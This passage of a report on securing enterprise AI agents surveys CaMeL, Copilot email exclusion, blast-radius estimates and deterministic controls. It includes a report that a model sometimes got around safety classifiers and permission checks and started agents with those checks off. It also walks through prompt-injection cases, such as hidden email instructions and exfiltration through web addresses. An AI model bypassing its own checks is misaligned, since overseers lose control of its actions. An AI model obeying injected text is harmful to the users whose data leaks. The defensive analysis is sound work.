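Both rules also fail to prevent the accidents. If a company satisfied them by keeping all outside text away from Copilot, Copilot would still show Brenda the layoff plan or summarise a labelled draft. Asana's connector searched the wrong customer's projects without any hostile text. At Meta, a colleague's honest question led to bad advice. The Rule of Two even allows an agent to access and change important systems, as long as its input is trustworthy. An accounting agent that read only the company's own records could satisfy the rule and still run up a $50,000 bill by repeating the same call.

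### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design that keeps an agent's plan separate from the untrusted text it reads. As Li and colleagues explain, CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but can't choose the agent's actions.

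Suppose an employee asks the agent to email Anna the delivery date from a supplier's latest message. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a program that finds the message, extracts the date, looks up Anna's address in the company directory and sends her the date.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and gives the message to the quarantined model, which returns a date.
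3. The software records that the date came from an outside message and keeps that record with anything it calculates from the date.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks whether the company's policy allows data from that source to go to Anna.

If the supplier's message also contains an instruction to forward the contract to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for sending anything. The program contains no step that forwards a contract, and the message can't add one. The worst result is probably a wrong delivery date.

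Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks such as handling email and making bookings. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL's security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That drop is modest for an agent that handles payments, but it might be too large for one that only sorts newsletters.

A later version extends the method to several agents that pass work to each other. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in a test called MultiAgentDojo. In a separate test, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with individual safeguards. The drop could be larger compared with agents that have no safeguards.

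CaMeL would probably have stopped the ServiceNow attack. The administrator asked only for a ticket to be categorised, so the plan would have had no step for copying another ticket. CaMeL would not have stopped ConfusedPilot, because a quarantined model can still report false sales figures as true. Stopping EchoLeak would also have required the chat window to block outside images, since the quarantined model's answer could contain one.

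The design works best when the request determines the steps. If an employee says, "Do whatever Anna asks in her email," the agent can't make a complete plan before reading the email. Li and colleagues say that specifying every legitimate sequence of actions for agents that accept such requests is an open challenge. CaMeL helps only indirectly against accidents. A company can inspect its program before it runs, but the privileged model can still misunderstand the user and plan to delete the wrong emails.

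### Keeping outside email away from Copilot

In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a simpler way to keep untrusted text out of Copilot, using a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes emails from external or untrusted domains. With the rule on, Copilot can't refer to these emails, summarise them or use them in an answer, but employees can still read them. Copilot can still use internal email and files.

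DLP normally protects sensitive data, but here it keeps potentially hostile text out. Microsoft's notice mentions only risks from external emails, not prompt injection. Still, the rule would have kept EchoLeak's email out of the model's input, however the attacker had worded it, and it should also keep out the emails that delivered the ReLeak attacks.

This rule would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the instructions arrived in a link. It also doesn't cover a file that an outside partner uploads to SharePoint. Because the rule is based on who sent the message, an attacker who takes over an employee's account could get past it. A colleague who forwards a supplier's email might also unknowingly bring the attacker's text inside, depending on how Microsoft treats forwarded messages.

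How much the rule disrupts work depends on the employee's job. Someone in payroll may hardly notice it, but someone in purchasing would lose Copilot's help with suppliers' messages. That probably explains why Microsoft leaves the rule off unless an administrator turns it on. A preview began in June 2026, and Microsoft has postponed the general release from January to June 2027, two years after the publication of EchoLeak. Companies that use the rule should test it in each mail folder, as they should with the rule for labelled email.

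### Measuring what an agent could do

A company can decide where an agent needs stronger controls by estimating the harm the agent could do if something went wrong. OpenAI proposes three measures. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The blast radius is the harm still possible despite enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

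OpenAI applies these measures to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The table adds invented details. The company has 20,000 cases and considers three ways to set up the agent.

| Set-up | Reachable surface | Blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all cases, sends email and opens web pages | 20,000 cases, any address, any website | All customers' details leak | The same |
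| As above, but a person approves each email | The same | The same, through web addresses | The same |
| Reads only the open case, needs approval for email and can't open web pages | One case and that customer's address | One customer gets a harmful or wrong reply if the reviewer misses it | A bad draft that nobody has sent |

Approval alone hardly improves the figures, because the agent can still put case details into a web address, much as EchoLeak did. OpenAI makes the more general point that approval can control the sending of a message but doesn't remove the agent's access to sensitive records or close other routes through which those records could leak. The third set-up is much safer because it restricts both what the agent can read and where it can send data.

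It also protects against accidents. In the first set-up, the agent might confuse two customers with the same surname and email one of them the other's medical details. In the third, the agent has access to only one customer's case. The reviewer is still needed because the agent could promise a refund that the company doesn't owe.

The estimates are only as reliable as the list of routes they are based on. A company using Copilot in early 2025 would probably not have listed a Microsoft Teams service as a way for data to reach an attacker. It is therefore safer to assume that any untested route is open.

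### Enforcement outside the model

When NIST asked in early 2026 how to secure agents, many respondents wanted some controls outside the model. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary of more than 80 replies, names Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike among those that called for at least one deterministic layer, in which ordinary software blocks forbidden actions. Examples in Perplexity's reply, by Li and colleagues, include lists of permitted tools, limits on how often an agent may delete files or move money, and checks on the details of each tool call.

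Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security software, so they could profit from this advice. But OpenAI, which develops models, also tells companies that instructions alone are a weak defence. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the project tells the agent to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. The agent might try to do both, but rules on the code repository would block the unsafe changes, and the agent would have no authority to put its work into production.

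A model may also work around controls when there is no attacker. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. In less than 0.01% of cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. A control that runs as separate software is not really outside the model if the agent can switch it off.

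Few respondents seem to think fixed rules are enough. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) says that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings, but that the model and the software around it bring risks those controls were not designed for. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, recommends combining fixed controls with defences that use reasoning. Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, which represents software companies, told NIST that agents are hard to control with fixed rules because they switch between tools and behave unpredictably.

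BSA's objection is stronger for some rules than for others. A $25 limit on refunds works however unpredictable the agent is, because the software only has to compare two numbers. It is much harder to write a rule against a series of permitted steps that together produce a result nobody wanted, such as renewing a contract to keep invoices moving. Li and colleagues add that very detailed permissions are difficult to write, check and maintain, so a company that tries to cover everything may introduce mistakes into its rules.

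Tight limits may also remove the benefit of having an agent. CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, warned NIST that overly prescriptive or blanket regulation could hold back useful agents without making them much safer. CCIA was discussing government rules, which its members have an interest in keeping light, but a company's own rules can have a similar effect. OpenAI says that controls that make legitimate work difficult can discourage people from using an agent or push them towards less governed tools. An employee who can't get Copilot to read a supplier's email may paste it into a personal chatbot, together with the confidential contract. The company's permissions and logs would not cover that chatbot.

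Weak security can also keep companies from using agents. Riggs and colleagues found that NIST's respondents widely agreed that security concerns were a barrier to adoption, and CoreView's survey suggests the same about Copilot. A reliable limit may therefore let a company give an agent more to do. For example, a company that knows its agent can't refund more than $25 can let it handle small refunds without approval, while one that relies on the model's judgement may want a person to review them all.

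Li and colleagues suggest that users set a level of risk above which the agent must ask for confirmation. For example, an agent could read the open case and save a draft freely, but ask before emailing a customer. A manipulated model might rate a dangerous action as safe, so the company could have ordinary software apply the threshold to facts such as the amount of money, the number of records or whether the recipient is outside the company. OpenAI also recommends telling the operator which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, so that an employee with a legitimate need has an alternative to using a personal chatbot.
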